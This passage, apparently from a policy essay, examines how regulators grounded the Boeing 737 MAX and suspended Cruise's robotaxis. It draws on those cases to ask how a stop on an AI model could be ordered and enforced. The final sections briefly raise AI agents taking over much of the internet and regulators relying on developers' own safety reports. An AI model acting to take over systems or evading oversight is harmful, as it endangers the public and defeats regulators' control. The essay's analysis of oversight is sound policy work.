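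Some of Boeing's delegated employees knew about relevant problems. In 2013 one of them agreed that Boeing should avoid presenting MCAS as a new function, a label that might have meant higher costs and more pilot training. In 2016 another raised concerns inside the company about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, but didn't pass them on to the FAA, and no rule required him to. In a Boeing simulator test, one of the company's pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS, though federal guidelines assume four. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the delegated employees who replied said they had experienced "undue pressure".

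The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blamed regulatory capture. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, described much the same weakness in milder language. It concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the delegation system didn't give the Boeing staff acting for the FAA enough independence.

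Boeing was under pressure to catch up with its rival Airbus, and Homeland Security Newswire cites the MAX as a case of self-regulation failing for that reason. But the MAX was co-regulated, because the FAA could have taken back any task it had delegated to Boeing. The FAA needed to understand MCAS to know which tasks to take back.

### The warning the FAA already had

The FAA made some of its decisions knowing that the MAX was at risk of more crashes. After the first crash, a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, the agency reminded pilots how to respond if the plane forced its nose down, and decided that MCAS needed a redesign. In December its engineers estimated that, without a fix, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet.

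The FAA nevertheless let the aircraft keep flying, because it expected Boeing to finish the new software by July 2019 and trusted pilots to cope until then. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more in the five months between the crashes. Better information would have helped the FAA during certification, but by the end of 2018 its own staff had given it a serious warning, and it still judged that the aircraft could fly until the fix was ready.

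### Four days in March 2019

On Sunday 10 March, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

On Monday, China's regulator grounded the country's fleet of about 100 737 MAX jets. Boeing said it saw no need for new guidance to airlines, according to The Daily Beast's *Boeing Issues No New Guidance for 737 MAX 8 Operators*. The FAA told foreign authorities that it had no data to justify action.

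On Tuesday, Australia, Singapore, Britain, France and Germany were among the countries that stopped the MAX from flying. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suspended it across Europe from 3 p.m. Washington time as a precaution. Boeing said it still had "full confidence" in the aircraft. It told FlightGlobal that other regulators had made the decisions they thought right for their home markets, and pointed out that the FAA had ordered nothing new. The FAA relied heavily on Boeing for its information.

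Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, also called President Trump that day to assure him the plane was safe. At 6:10 p.m., the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, announced that the agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft" (FAA, 2021).

On Wednesday morning, Boeing asked for an urgent call with Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety. He later told the House committee's staff that Boeing showed him the overlaid paths of the two flights, which matched. Investigators in Ethiopia had also found a part showing that the wing flaps were retracted, which is when MCAS can operate. Bahrami went to Elwell's office and said, "we need to ground the fleet".

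The FAA issued its order at 3 p.m., hours after Canada joined some 40 other countries in barring the MAX (Miller and Gillies, 2019). The same day, Boeing (2019) repeated that it had full confidence in the aircraft but recommended suspending the entire global fleet of 371, saying it wanted to be cautious and to reassure the public.

Accounts differ on why the FAA finally grounded the 737 MAX. Bahrami credited the new evidence. The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) emphasises that Trump called for an emergency order and that the agency "followed with just such an order". Both probably mattered, as did the embarrassment of being almost the last major regulator to act.

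The authorities also differed on what had to be proved. China and EASA grounded the aircraft until it could be shown to be safe, while the FAA let it fly until there was evidence that the crashes had a common cause. After two similar crashes of a new model in five months, grounding it was the better choice. If China and EASA had been wrong, airlines would have lost some money and passengers would have missed some flights. A rule for AI would need to settle in advance whether safety or danger must be proved, because a developer and a regulator who disagree about a model's danger will often both lack proof.

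### How one country's ban spread

Each of these orders had limits. For example, neither EASA nor the FAA could stop a domestic flight in Brazil. According to EASA's *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019), the European directive for foreign airlines applied only to those with EASA's authorisation, and only to their commercial flights into, within or out of the EU. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) covered American operators and anyone flying the MAX in American territory.

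But an airline can't fly an aircraft to a country that won't let it land. When Britain closed its airspace to the MAX, two Turkish Airlines flights on their way there turned back. Some airlines, including ones in Brazil and South Africa, grounded their MAXs without waiting for an order. Each ban also made it harder for the remaining regulators to explain to passengers why they hadn't acted.

Boeing's recommendation to suspend MAX flights worldwide covered more aircraft than any single government's order, but most of them were already grounded by then. The company had defended the MAX for as long as the FAA did, and recommended the suspension only when its home regulator was about to act or had just done so.

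The groundings stopped airlines from flying the MAX, but Boeing kept building it until January 2020, by which time about 400 undelivered aircraft were in storage. A ban on releasing an AI model would restrict its developer even less, because the developer could still use the model internally, while Boeing gained little from its parked aircraft.

### Why the return took longer than the stop

The bans had spread in three days, but it took more than two years for the major regulators to lift them.

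| Authority | Stopped the MAX | Let it return |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | 20 January 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
| China | 11 March 2019 | Approved design changes in December 2021; passenger flights resumed in January 2023 |

Before the crashes, foreign regulators had largely relied on the FAA's judgement of American aircraft. After the crashes, EASA carried out its own review and test flights. Canada and the EU also let pilots switch off a distracting false stall warning, but the FAA did not. China took even longer to let the plane fly again. Its trade dispute with the United States may have contributed to the delay, though Chinese officials gave safety reasons.

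Regulators get little blame for waiting a few more months, but approving too early could lead to another crash. AI companies therefore have some reason to fear that a stop that spreads from one country to others will last longer than the danger. Agreed conditions for lifting the stop would help, as long as each government could still check for itself whether the company had met them.

Boeing's conduct during the review gave foreign regulators good reason to check. In October 2019 it handed over messages in which two employees discussed the original certification, and admitted that it had found them months earlier. The FAA said it was disappointed. Staff investigators for the Republican-chaired Senate Commerce Committee later found that, during recertification, Boeing had improperly influenced FAA tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

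### What Congress changed

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The agency must now approve the employees a manufacturer chooses for its certification unit, and it assigns its own advisers to them. Managers who interfere with these employees' work can face penalties. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain critical decisions.

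These changes directly address what went wrong with MCAS, but Boeing still pays the people who check its designs for the FAA. In February 2024, a review panel created by the law reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for managers to interfere, but that managers could still retaliate, for example through decisions on pay. The Department of Transportation OIG still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the rule on adding new technology to old designs, as Boeing did with the MAX.

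The FAA acted faster the next time. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight, and the agency grounded similar aircraft the following day. It then limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month until the company improved its quality control, and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. This is a rare example of a regulator setting the pace of one company's work without stopping it, much as Amodei wants governments to do with AI. The FAA could set this limit because Boeing needs its approval to manufacture aircraft.

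The groundings also cost Boeing far more than its fines had. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the company paid $12 million in 2015 to settle a series of safety cases and then repeated some of the same failures. By January 2020, it expected the MAX grounding to cost more than $18 billion.

### Who controlled Cruise's cars

In the United States, control of driverless cars is more divided than control of aircraft. No federal agency licenses companies to run robotaxis, so the rules depend largely on the state. In California, a company needs permission from one state agency to put driverless cars on the road and from another to charge passengers.

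| Authority | What it controlled | What it did about Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| City of San Francisco | No permits for driverless cars | Opposed the expansion of the service |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Permits to test and operate driverless cars | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Permission to carry paying passengers | Suspended its permission too; penalty of $112,500 in 2024 |
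| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Vehicle defects and crash reports nationwide | Investigated; penalty of $1.5 million in 2024 |
| US Justice Department | Federal crimes | Fine of $500,000 in 2024 |

In August 2023, California's utilities commission let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials objected that robotaxis had been getting in the way of fire engines, but only the state could refuse permission, even though the city's residents were the people most exposed to the cars. A week after the decision, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The state's motor vehicle department asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated, and the company agreed.

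### The collision and what Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

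Cruise met regulators the next day. More than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging, according to an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired. The company's representatives didn't mention it in the meetings. The motor vehicle department said it had seen video only up to the first stop and learned of the dragging from another government agency. The department received the full video ten days after the meeting.

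Cruise insisted that it had shown the department everything. Quinn Emanuel concluded that staff had tried to play the full video but that poor internet connections had interrupted it in some meetings. The firm thought staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself". Even if so, an employee could have told the officials in one sentence what had happened.

The explanation is less convincing for the company's written report. Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash within a day, and its report left out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. It avoided a trial by paying the fine and agreeing to cooperate. Boeing made a similar agreement in January 2021, when it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

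Cruise had to give its account to several regulators, which made it harder to hide what had happened. When they compared what Cruise had told them, the department discovered what was missing. If only one AI regulator received developers' safety reports, an omission might go unnoticed for longer.

### A nationwide pause two days after the order

On 24 October, the motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits for cars without a human driver, with immediate effect. It said that the cars weren't safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

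The order applied only in California. On 26 October, Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere, including in Phoenix, Austin and Houston, and said it needed to "rebuild public trust". Texas didn't require a state permit for driverless cars at the time, so its officials had none to suspend. In November, Cruise also paused its cars that had safety drivers and recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles.

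The nationwide pause was legally voluntary, but Cruise had known about the dragging for more than three weeks and kept carrying passengers until California acted. After that, it would have struggled to explain why software that California considered unsafe was safe enough to use in Houston. An accusation of dishonesty was also more likely to hurt Cruise in other states than a dispute about a local traffic rule would have been.

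Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had put driverless cars back on public roads. The state and federal penalties came to about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise.

Waymo kept its permits and continued to carry passengers in San Francisco. An order against one company rewards rivals that have behaved better, which gives every company a reason to be careful. Such an order doesn't help when all the companies are building something equally dangerous. If California had decided that no driverless car was safe enough, it would have had to suspend Waymo as well.

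### Where AI differs

The FAA and California could act within hours because Boeing's customers and Cruise already needed their permission to operate. The US Commerce Department had no comparable licence to withdraw when it wanted to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, so it used export controls, though it was unclear whether they applied to the model. Most American developers need no such permission to train models, just as Cruise needed none to drive in Texas.

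Like Cruise, Anthropic then shut down more than the order required. A company that runs its model on its own computers can stop it everywhere within minutes, which is faster than any airline can ground a fleet.

A national ban also protects people less well from AI than from aircraft. Banning the MAX from European airspace prevents it from crashing on a European city, but a model that is unavailable in Europe can still attack a European hospital from a computer elsewhere.

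Regulators could also check what Boeing and Cruise told them. Canada had satellite tracking of the Ethiopian flight, investigators had the wreckage, and the San Francisco collision took place on a public street. AI training leaves no such evidence in public view, so officials would depend on the developer even more than the FAA depended on Boeing. The Boeing engineer who worried about MCAS in 2016 had no duty to tell the FAA. A law on AI could require the people who run a developer's safety tests to report such concerns to the regulator.

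Even with good information, the FAA let the MAX keep flying after one crash and grounded it only after a second. Aviation regulators can often learn from accidents because each one, however terrible, harms only the people on board and nearby. If Amodei is right that a swarm of AI agents could soon take over much of the internet, officials may have to order a stop based on test results alone, and the FAA didn't act on similar evidence in December 2018.
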